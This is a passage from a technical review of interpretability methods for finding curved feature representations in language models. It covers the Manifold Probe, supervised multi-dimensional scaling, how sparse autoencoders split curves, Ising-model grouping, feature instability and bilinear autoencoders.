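Wide intervals hide any structure inside them, but narrowing them leaves fewer examples in each. The classifier also has no information about which intervals are neighbours.

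### What the Manifold Probe optimises

Modell's Manifold Probe replaces the intervals with smooth functions. Besides the weights w and the constant b, it learns its own target, a function f(z), which it builds from many overlapping bumps h₁, h₂, … (cubic B-splines):

f(z) = β₁h₁(z) + β₂h₂(z) + …

Choosing f therefore means choosing the list of numbers β. The probe minimises

Σᵢ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ_w‖w‖² + λ_f ∫ f″(z)² dz.

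The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder to memorise the training examples. The third penalises sharp bends in f, because otherwise f could jump up and down between neighbouring values to match noise. λ_w and λ_f set the strengths of the two penalties.

Without further conditions, setting f, w and b to zero would give a perfect score. Modell therefore requires f to have an average of zero and a mean square of 1 over the training examples, which rules out every constant function. After finding the best function, f₁, the probe searches for more functions one at a time, requiring each to be uncorrelated with all the earlier ones so that it doesn't find f₁ again.

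Each w reads a function f from the activations, but drawing the curve requires u, the direction in which the model writes f. The directions w and u can differ because a good readout avoids directions where other content varies a lot. A second regression predicts the whole activation from f. Its solution is u, the average of f(z)(x − x̄), where x̄ is the average activation. With d functions, the estimated curve is φ̂(z) = u₁f₁(z) + … + u_d f_d(z), the same form as the curve φ(z) given earlier.

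### The solution, traced on a circle

The problem looks circular, since the best f depends on w and the best w depends on f, but it has an exact solution. Let X be the matrix of activations and H the matrix of bump values, with one row per example and the averages subtracted. For any β, the targets are Hβ, and penalised regression predicts them as AHβ, where

A = X(XᵀX + λ_w I)⁻¹Xᵀ.

Substituting the best w into the objective leaves an expression in β alone, βᵀMβ, with

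M = Hᵀ(I − A)H + λ_f S.

S is the matrix for which βᵀSβ equals the integral in the bend penalty. The condition on the mean square becomes βᵀΣβ = 1, where Σ = HᵀH/n and n is the number of examples. The solutions satisfy

Mβ = νΣβ.

This is a generalised eigenvalue problem. In an ordinary one, Σ would be the identity matrix. The solution with the smallest ν gives f₁, the next smallest gives f₂, and so on. Each ν is its function's objective value, so without penalties the function's R² on the training examples is 1 − ν/n.

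The idealised week shows what the method finds. Each day has one example, with activation (cos θ, sin θ). There is no noise and there are no penalties, and f can take any value on each day. Any f that averages zero over the week is a sum of waves with one, two or three peaks. A linear readout reproduces the waves with one peak exactly and can't predict the others at all.

| Functions | ν | R² |
|---|---|---|
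| cos θ, sin θ | 0 | 1 |
| cos 2θ, sin 2θ | 7 | 0 |
| cos 3θ, sin 3θ | 7 | 0 |

The probe returns cosine and sine, each multiplied by √2 to give a mean square of 1. It could also return a rotated version of the pair, since cosine and sine have the same ν. The second regression gives u₁ = (0.71, 0) and u₂ = (0, 0.71), so φ̂ is exactly (cos θ, sin θ). A circular probe would find the same circle, but only if the researcher had already chosen sine and cosine as the targets.

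The probe can also produce a misleading circle. If each day has its own direction, all six waves are perfectly readable, and their order depends only on the bend penalty. For bumps that wrap around the week, this penalty is 16 times as large for waves with two peaks as for waves with one. The one-peak cosine and sine therefore come first, and plotting them produces a circle that results from the penalty. The other four functions are just as readable, so researchers should check the R² of later functions as well as plotting the first few.

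In practice, Modell finds the solution by alternating between two ordinary regressions, one for w with f fixed and one for f with w fixed. Under mild conditions, this converges to the same answer. It also lets Modell use standard statistical formulas to choose the strength of both penalties from the data, separately for each function.

### Dates and places in Llama 2 7B

Modell tested the probe on 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020 and 17,381 places in the mainland US, all from data that Gurnee and Tegmark had collected. Modell gave Llama 2 7B each title with its creator, or each place name, and recorded the activation at the last token. Modell trained the probe on half the examples and tested it on the other half.

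For dates, the most readable function was almost the same as the year, so ordinary regression had already found the best single target. For places, the most readable function had a higher R² than either latitude or longitude. In both cases, other functions were also readable, which means the representations curve through more dimensions than a flat timeline or map would need.

To interpret these functions, Modell rotated them with Varimax, which finds combinations of them that are close to zero for most values. Five functions of time became bumps that roughly separate the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. These bumps were only moderately readable, with an R² between 0.34 and 0.44. Many of the 32 functions of place became bumps over individual states.

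The bumps for states seem more informative than those for decades. Varimax favours localised functions, so it would probably turn any small set of smooth waves along a timeline into a row of bumps, whether or not the model represents decades as units. Bumps that match particular states are less likely to be a product of the method, so they suggest that the model stores which state a place is in. This brings back Gurnee and Tegmark's worry that a probe could assemble a map from separate regional features.

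Modell also tested whether the model uses the curve for time, with 200 works from each of the seven decades. For each of these 1,400 works, Modell asked for the release date and steered the activation at the end of the title:

x + 100 φ̂(z),

where z is the target year. Modell tried 70 target years at each of the 32 layers and measured how much probability the model gave to years within two years of the target. Steering had some success, mostly at layers 8 to 14. The effect dropped sharply after layer 15 and had disappeared by layer 20. The model still answered with a year about as often as before, except when the target was in the 1950s.

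This is evidence that the directions the probe finds affect the answer. It doesn't show that following the curve works better than moving in a straight line, because Modell compared the results only with unsteered runs. The steering also used a multiplier of 100. By the formula for φ̂, a multiplier of 1 would match the curve's natural size, so 100 pushes the activation far from the curve. The experiment therefore tests a separate direction for each year more than it tests the curve connecting them.

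### What the Manifold Probe needs

The theory behind the probe assumes that the rest of the activation is independent of the concept. Release dates don't fully satisfy this assumption. A disco song is likely to be from the 1970s, so the curve for time may include directions for disco. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) removes a concept from the activations and then fits the shape again, which could serve as a check. If removing musical genre changed the curve for time a lot, part of the curve was probably about genre.

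The theory also assumes that the concept's contribution adds to everything else. Sarfati and colleagues found a case where this fails. They fitted one curve to the average activations for different means, with the standard deviation fixed at 100, and another to the average activations for different standard deviations, with the mean fixed at 500. If the two contributions added, these curves would predict the activations for every other combination of mean and standard deviation, but the predictions were wrong. The curve for the mean must therefore change with the standard deviation. If both varied in the data, the Manifold Probe would return a kind of average curve, which might not match the curve for any particular standard deviation.

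The probe also needs many labelled examples compared with the number of dimensions. Modell estimates that the largest current models might require tens of thousands of examples. The experiment on dates had about 14,750 training examples for 4,096 dimensions. When there is less data, Modell suggests using PCA first to reduce the number of dimensions. But PCA could discard the feature. In Mistral 7B, for example, the main principal components didn't show the circle of answers.

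### Comparing candidate shapes

The Manifold Probe leaves the researcher to interpret whatever curve it finds. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, start from a list of shapes and measure how well each one fits. A shape is a rule for the distance between two labels. If δ is the difference between two dates as a fraction of the year, the distances are

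- δ for a line
- 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ)) for a circle
- 0 for identical labels and 1 for all others, for separate clusters.

The other candidates are a semicircle, a circle measured in whole steps, and logarithmic versions of the line and semicircle. For each shape, supervised multi-dimensional scaling (SMDS) works as follows:

1. Calculate the ideal distance d between every pair of labels.
2. Use classical multi-dimensional scaling, a standard method, to place the labels as points in three dimensions with approximately those distances.
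3. Fit a linear map W from the activations to these points by penalised regression.
4. Apply W to new activations and calculate the stress, S = Σ(‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ², where both sums run over all pairs. A perfect fit gives zero.

For a circle, the points in step 2 are the cosine and sine of the angle, so SMDS amounts to a circular probe. SMDS extends this idea to any shape that a researcher can describe with distances, and scores the shapes on a common scale.

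Tiblias and colleagues tested models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on short puzzles about three people. One puzzle, for example, gave the time when each person took a bus and ended with "The first person that took a bus was".

| The question depends on | Best-fitting shape |
|---|---|
| Date in the year | circle |
| Season of a date | clusters |
| How long something lasts | logarithmic line |
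| How often something happens | logarithmic line |
| Location of a city | sphere |

In the first two rows, the dates appeared in the same kind of sentence, and only the question at the end differed. At the last token, the model had rearranged the dates to suit the question. The circle is harder to explain by the task, because finding the earliest date in a year doesn't require December to be next to January. It fits better with Karkada and colleagues' theory that text statistics put dates on a circle whatever the task. The logarithmic lines may partly reflect the data, since Tiblias and colleagues note that the labels they chose were spaced logarithmically.

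They also added random noise at the first layer to the dimensions that SMDS had found for dates. Accuracy fell even when the noise affected only two of these dimensions, while noise in fewer than 100 random dimensions had no detectable effect. So the model needs the information in the dimensions SMDS found, but noise there would reduce accuracy just as much whatever shape the dates formed.

### The risk of finding the shape one proposed

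Several shapes often fit almost equally well. For cities in Llama-3.2-3B, the sphere scored 2.29 and the next best shape scored 2.12 (measured as −log S, where higher is better). Tiblias and colleagues resampled the data 500 times and found that the best shape's lead was statistically significant. But this test shows only how consistently one shape wins, and a shape can win consistently even when its lead is too small to matter.

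As a control, they shuffled the labels. For durations in Llama, this lowered the score for a straight line from 2.17 to 0.47, so SMDS doesn't find a line in just any data. But this control can't detect a wrong shape fitted to the right labels. The table shows how that can happen, using the idealised week again but allowing SMDS six dimensions. It compares the flat circle with a circle bent so that all seven days are equally far apart.

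| Proposed shape | Stress on the flat circle | Stress on the bent circle |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 0 |
| Line | 0.22 | 0 |
| Seven clusters | 0.23 | 0 |

On the bent circle, every shape fits perfectly, because a linear map can send seven points that are all the same distance from one another to any seven positions. A low stress shows that some projection of the activations has the proposed shape, but the activations themselves may have a different shape. This could explain some of the near ties, since the curves found in language models usually bend through several dimensions. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that models may keep several valid representations at once. They also acknowledge that SMDS can only test shapes that someone has proposed.

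Leaving out whole values makes the test much stricter. In *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of this kind, the recovered shape should include instances missing from the training data, such as new animals. Suppose a researcher fits a map from six of the days to a circle and then applies it to Sunday. If the days lie on a flat circle, Sunday lands where it should. If the days are all equally far apart, the smallest map that fits the other six puts Sunday near the centre, slightly towards the side opposite its correct position.

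The circle for dates partly passes this test. Tiblias and colleagues used at most 500 activations for 365 possible dates, so the training data must have lacked some of the test dates, though it probably included dates close to them.

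## Finding curved features without labels

Methods that start from labelled data can find curves only for concepts that someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, but each entry in its dictionary is a single direction, so it usually takes several entries to represent one curve. To find the curve, a researcher has to work out which of the dictionary's tens of thousands of entries belong together.

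### Why a sparse autoencoder cuts up a curve

The main reason is the sparsity penalty. Two entries at right angles span the plane of the weekday circle, but most points on the circle need both of them. A single entry that points at Tuesday is enough to rebuild Tuesday. For this reason, Engels and colleagues argued that an autoencoder would learn many entries for a circle instead of two.

A short calculation gives the size of the incentive. Suppose n entries point in evenly spaced directions around a circle of radius 1, and the autoencoder rebuilds each point exactly from the entries on either side of it. The two strengths then add up, on average, to

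(n/π) tan(π/n),

which is 1.27 for four entries, 1.05 for eight and 1.006 for 24. If the penalty is on total strength, the autoencoder always gains from another entry, but less each time. This fits the slight improvements that Michaud and colleagues measured on their artificial circle.

Common curves could use up autoencoder entries that would otherwise go to rare features. In one simulation, the most common feature was a curve, and extra entries for it kept helping a little. An autoencoder with 100 million entries found only 3 million features.

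But when the radius of the artificial shapes varied too, the autoencoders stopped improving after about two entries per dimension, one for each direction along an axis. The encoder probably explains this. An entry fires when w·x exceeds a threshold. If every point is equally far from the centre, the threshold can limit the entry to a short arc. If the distance varies, the arc widens as the feature gets more intense, so an entry for Tuesday also fires on Monday when the feature is intense.

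Michaud and colleagues also examined published autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and found that few entries pointed in almost the same direction as another entry. Dozens of entries on a flat circle would produce such near-duplicates, so that kind of crowding is probably rare. Entries along a curve that bends through many dimensions would be harder to spot this way, and the researchers do not settle how much of a problem curves are in practice.

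### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues describe an activation as an additive mixture of manifolds,

x = m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + …

where each m is a point on a different curve or surface, and only a few of them are present at once. If every curve is a straight ray, this is the ordinary sum of directions. Below, k is the surrounding dimension of a curve, which is two for a circle.

An autoencoder *captures* a curve if a fixed group of at most k entries can rebuild every point on it to within a small error. The same entries fire along the whole curve, and only their strengths change from point to point. In *shattering*, each entry covers a different stretch of the curve. In *dilution*, a redundant mix of the two, several entries with heavily overlapping ranges fire at each point, and the curve uses far more than k entries in total. All three can give a low reconstruction error,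 so you can't tell from the error which has happened.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows under certain conditions:

- Some k entries in the dictionary span exactly the subspace that contains the curve.
- The reconstruction error is low.
- The cosine similarity between any two entries in the dictionary, positive or negative, is smaller than 1/(2k − 1). The limit is 1/3 for a circle and 1/11 for a curve that fills six dimensions.
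- An idealised search chooses which entries fire, in place of the trained encoder.

These conditions already include much of the conclusion. A plane can hold only two directions whose similarity to each other is between −1/3 and 1/3, so a dictionary that meets the third condition can't use extra entries to divide up a circle. We can therefore infer little from the theorem about whether training will produce such a dictionary.

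The idealised search can also use negative strengths, which an ordinary sparse autoencoder can't. Without them, two entries can't rebuild a whole circle centred on zero unless the autoencoder adds a constant to every activation, including those from text that mentions no day. A cone like the one for weekdays in GPT-2 is easier to capture, because three entries placed around it can rebuild every day using only positive strengths.

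### Dilution in artificial data and in Llama

The first test used data with known shapes. Bhalla and colleagues took circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments, each in six versions, for 48 instances in total. Each data point was the sum of points from four of these instances, in a space of 128 dimensions. They trained autoencoders with 512 entries that kept only the 3 to 25 strongest for each input. They then measured how well each shape could be rebuilt from about as many entries as it has dimensions.

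The score was highest when the autoencoder kept about four entries active. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared entries, and with many more, redundant entries fired at each point. The shapes fill 2.6 dimensions on average, so strictly capturing four of them at once would take about ten active entries. Four entries therefore gave the best score but captured the shapes only partially.

For the test on a real model, they trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 entries. The standard type penalises the total strength of the active entries. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry, TopK keeps the k strongest entries for each token, and BatchTopK applies a similar limit across a batch of tokens. Matryoshka trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones. The concepts included days, years, ages, colours and temperatures.

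The variance explained, averaged over concepts and types, kept rising well beyond k entries before it levelled off. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current autoencoders dilute curves. This average doesn't show whether some types or concepts came closer to capture.

In prompts that state a date, for example, some entries fired for years ending in a particular digit, while others fired for a particular decade. An entry for years ending in 3 and an entry for the 1950s together identify 1953, but neither looks like part of a timeline when examined alone.

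Llama's tokenizer may explain part of this pattern. It splits 1953 into "195" and "3", and the researchers recorded activations at the last token, so an entry that fires every ten years may just be detecting the token "3".

### Grouping entries that point in similar directions

Engels and colleagues found their circles by grouping dictionary entries and then examining the activations rebuilt from one group at a time. The simplest version of their method links every pair of entries whose cosine similarity is above a threshold and treats each connected set of entries as a group. They also used spectral clustering, a standard method for dividing a graph into groups.

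A chain of neighbours can connect two dissimilar entries and put them in the same group. On a flat circle with one entry per day of the week, neighbouring days have a similarity of 0.62 and days three apart have −0.90, but any threshold below 0.62 puts all seven days in one group.

The method fails if the circle bends until all seven days are equally far apart, because every pair then has a similarity of −0.17 and the clustering doesn't link them. The weekday entries in GPT-2 evidently had enough in common to form a group, probably because of the large shared part that makes their shape a cone. Clustering by direction may therefore find mainly curves whose values share such a part, which could be one reason the search found so few.

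Bhalla and colleagues raise similar objections. A few entries that together capture a curve may be nearly at right angles to one another, and entries that each cover a different stretch of the curve need not point in similar directions either. They compared five measures of similarity on the three most relevant entries for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature). Neither cosine similarity nor the correlation between the entries' strengths separated the concepts. Measures based on which entries fire together worked best, though the test covered only nine entries.

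### Grouping entries that fire together

The method that Bhalla and colleagues prefer uses an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It ignores how strongly an entry fires and sets sᵢ to +1 if entry i is active and −1 if it isn't. The probability of a whole pattern of active and inactive entries is then proportional to

exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ )

where the first sum runs over all pairs of entries. The number hᵢ accounts for how often entry i fires overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ describes the direct link between i and j when the state of every other entry is fixed. Switching j on multiplies the odds that i fires by exp(4Jᵢⱼ). A coupling of 0.5 therefore makes the odds about seven times higher, and a coupling of −0.5 makes them about seven times lower.

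In the Ising model, an entry that fires on almost everything has a high h and weak couplings. A simpler method, counting how often two entries fire together, would make that entry seem related to all the others. The coupling between two entries is also close to zero if they fire together only because each tends to fire with a third.

The couplings should also show how the autoencoder has represented a curve. They are positive between entries that capture the curve, because those entries fire together, and negative between entries that shatter it, because those entries exclude one another. Dilution gives a mix of positive and negative couplings.

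Calculating the probabilities exactly would require summing over every possible pattern, so Bhalla and colleagues fit the model by predicting each entry's state from the states of all the others. They then use a standard algorithm to look for groups of entries with strong couplings of either sign. Finally, they use PCA to check that the strengths within each group vary in only a few directions.

In the artificial data, the groups matched the true shapes most cleanly when 8 to 16 entries were active, which fits the estimate of ten for capture. In Llama, the method recovered shapes for temperature, colour and political bias, all of which the researchers had already found using labels. It also found a shape they had not been looking for, which represents uncertainty in scientific writing, such as degrees of measurement error and imprecision. The evidence for this shape is a plot of the activations,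 which doesn't establish that the model uses it.

A strong coupling doesn't prove that two entries belong to the same curve. Entries for different dog breeds would also exclude one another, even if each breed had its own unrelated direction. Positive couplings can come from subjects that often occur together, such as disco and the 1970s.

Bhalla and colleagues call recovery after training "possible but unreliable". Many entries respond to more than one thing, which blurs the couplings, and the mixed signs that dilution produces don't form clear groups. They found dilution in Llama, so the method is weakest on the kind of model where researchers most need it.

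### Whether curves explain unstable features and brittle steering

Bhalla and colleagues also argue that curved features account for some well-known problems with sparse autoencoders. One is instability, meaning that an autoencoder retrained from different random starting weights learns partly different entries. We should expect this if a curve can be divided equally well in many ways. Bhalla and colleagues compared different autoencoders and found that the directions of the entries matched poorly, but the entries' activations along a given curve matched well.

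In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied instability on a larger scale by training 96 TopK autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the starting weights. They counted an entry as reappearing in another run if that run had an entry with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52% of entries reappeared in nearly every run and 10% in almost none. Longer training reduced the unstable share to about 8%.

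The unstable entries differed from run to run, but together they filled much the same subspace each time. This supports the idea that autoencoders divide the same structure in different ways. However, the subspace's effective dimension was about 60% of the full space's dimension, so it can't be a single low-dimensional curve, though it could contain many.

Curvature isn't necessary for the effect either, because crowding many features into a few dimensions is enough to make them unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect in artificial data made only of straight directions. The 80 directions spread through the full 32-dimensional space reappeared almost every time, but the 20 that shared a plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

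Instability also depends on the type of autoencoder. On the same GPT-2 activations, standard autoencoders had fewer than 1% unstable entries, though they reconstructed the activations less accurately. The unstable entries in the TopK autoencoders mostly responded to surface details, such as fragments of words, and removing them did little harm. Curves for concepts such as years and colours may explain some of the instability, but are unlikely to explain most.

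The other problem is that steering with a single entry is often ineffective or unpredictable. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this is because each entry covers only part of a curve, so strengthening it pushes the activation off the curve. On the flat weekday circle, for example, adding Tuesday's vector to Monday's gives a point in the direction halfway between the two days, but 1.8 times as far from the centre as either.

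But single-entry steering would have a similar problem if the days were seven separate features, because adding Tuesday doesn't remove Monday. In the experiments, moving between the averages for neighbouring values did change Llama's output smoothly. That supports steering along the curve, but it doesn't explain why steering with single entries fails.

### Bilinear autoencoders

Bhalla and colleagues regard grouping entries after training as a workaround, and want tools that look for curves and surfaces from the start. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, had already proposed one. Each unit of a bilinear autoencoder multiplies two linear readouts,

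(l·x)(r·x),

and a sum of such products can describe shapes that a single direction can't. One such sum is the squared distance from the centre of the weekday circle. It responds equally to every day, whereas an ordinary sparse autoencoder would need several entries to cover the same circle. It indicates that a weekday is present and how strongly, but not which day it is. To find the day, a researcher projects the activation onto the circle's plane, which they can calculate from the autoencoder's weights.

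A bilinear autoencoder is trained to rebuild the products of all pairs of coordinates, xᵢxⱼ, instead of the activation. With 1,024 dimensions there are more than a million products, but a mathematical shortcut lets us compute the total error without listing them. One drawback is that the units respond identically to an activation x and its opposite, −x, because both have the same products.

To find units that belong together, Dooms and Gauderis added a narrower layer that forces the autoencoder to combine them. They took groups of ten units that interacted strongly, used the weights to calculate each group's three most important directions, and plotted activations along those directions. Because the plot is a linear projection, any shape in it must be present in the activations.

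The researchers inspected about 50 groups from layer 18 of the small language model Qwen3-0.6B. Most concepts looked linear, but roughly half also showed some non-linear structure. One of the clearest examples was an off-centre circle for the first digits of a year. The researchers judged the shapes by eye and chose the most interesting ones to present, so the proportion is only a rough guide to how common curved features are.

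*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) uses an autoencoder that learns the groups during training. The researchers compared three versions on the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model. In the atomic version, each unit is the square of one linear readout. In the composite version, it is a weighted sum of a limited number of these squares, and in the quadratic version it can combine any number of them. The quadratic version had the lowest reconstruction error and the atomic version the highest.

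Dooms and colleagues take this as evidence that multidimensional features are common. The order of the errors is weak evidence for this, because each version can do everything the more restricted ones can. The shapes of the units are more informative. Five dimensions were enough to describe most composite units well, and some of these units covered clusters or gradual transitions between meanings. But the quadratic units spread over most of the available dimensions, and compact shapes appeared only when the design required them, so their compactness partly reflects the method.

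Bilinear autoencoders don't remove the instability either. Dooms and Gauderis found that the overall reconstructions of autoencoders trained from different starting weights were over 99% similar. But when Dooms and colleagues compared individual units across different sparsity settings, the match was only 15% to 50%, although the units' combined subspaces matched by more than 90% when the settings were similar. Neither paper tests whether editing these units changes what the model does, and both leave that to later work.
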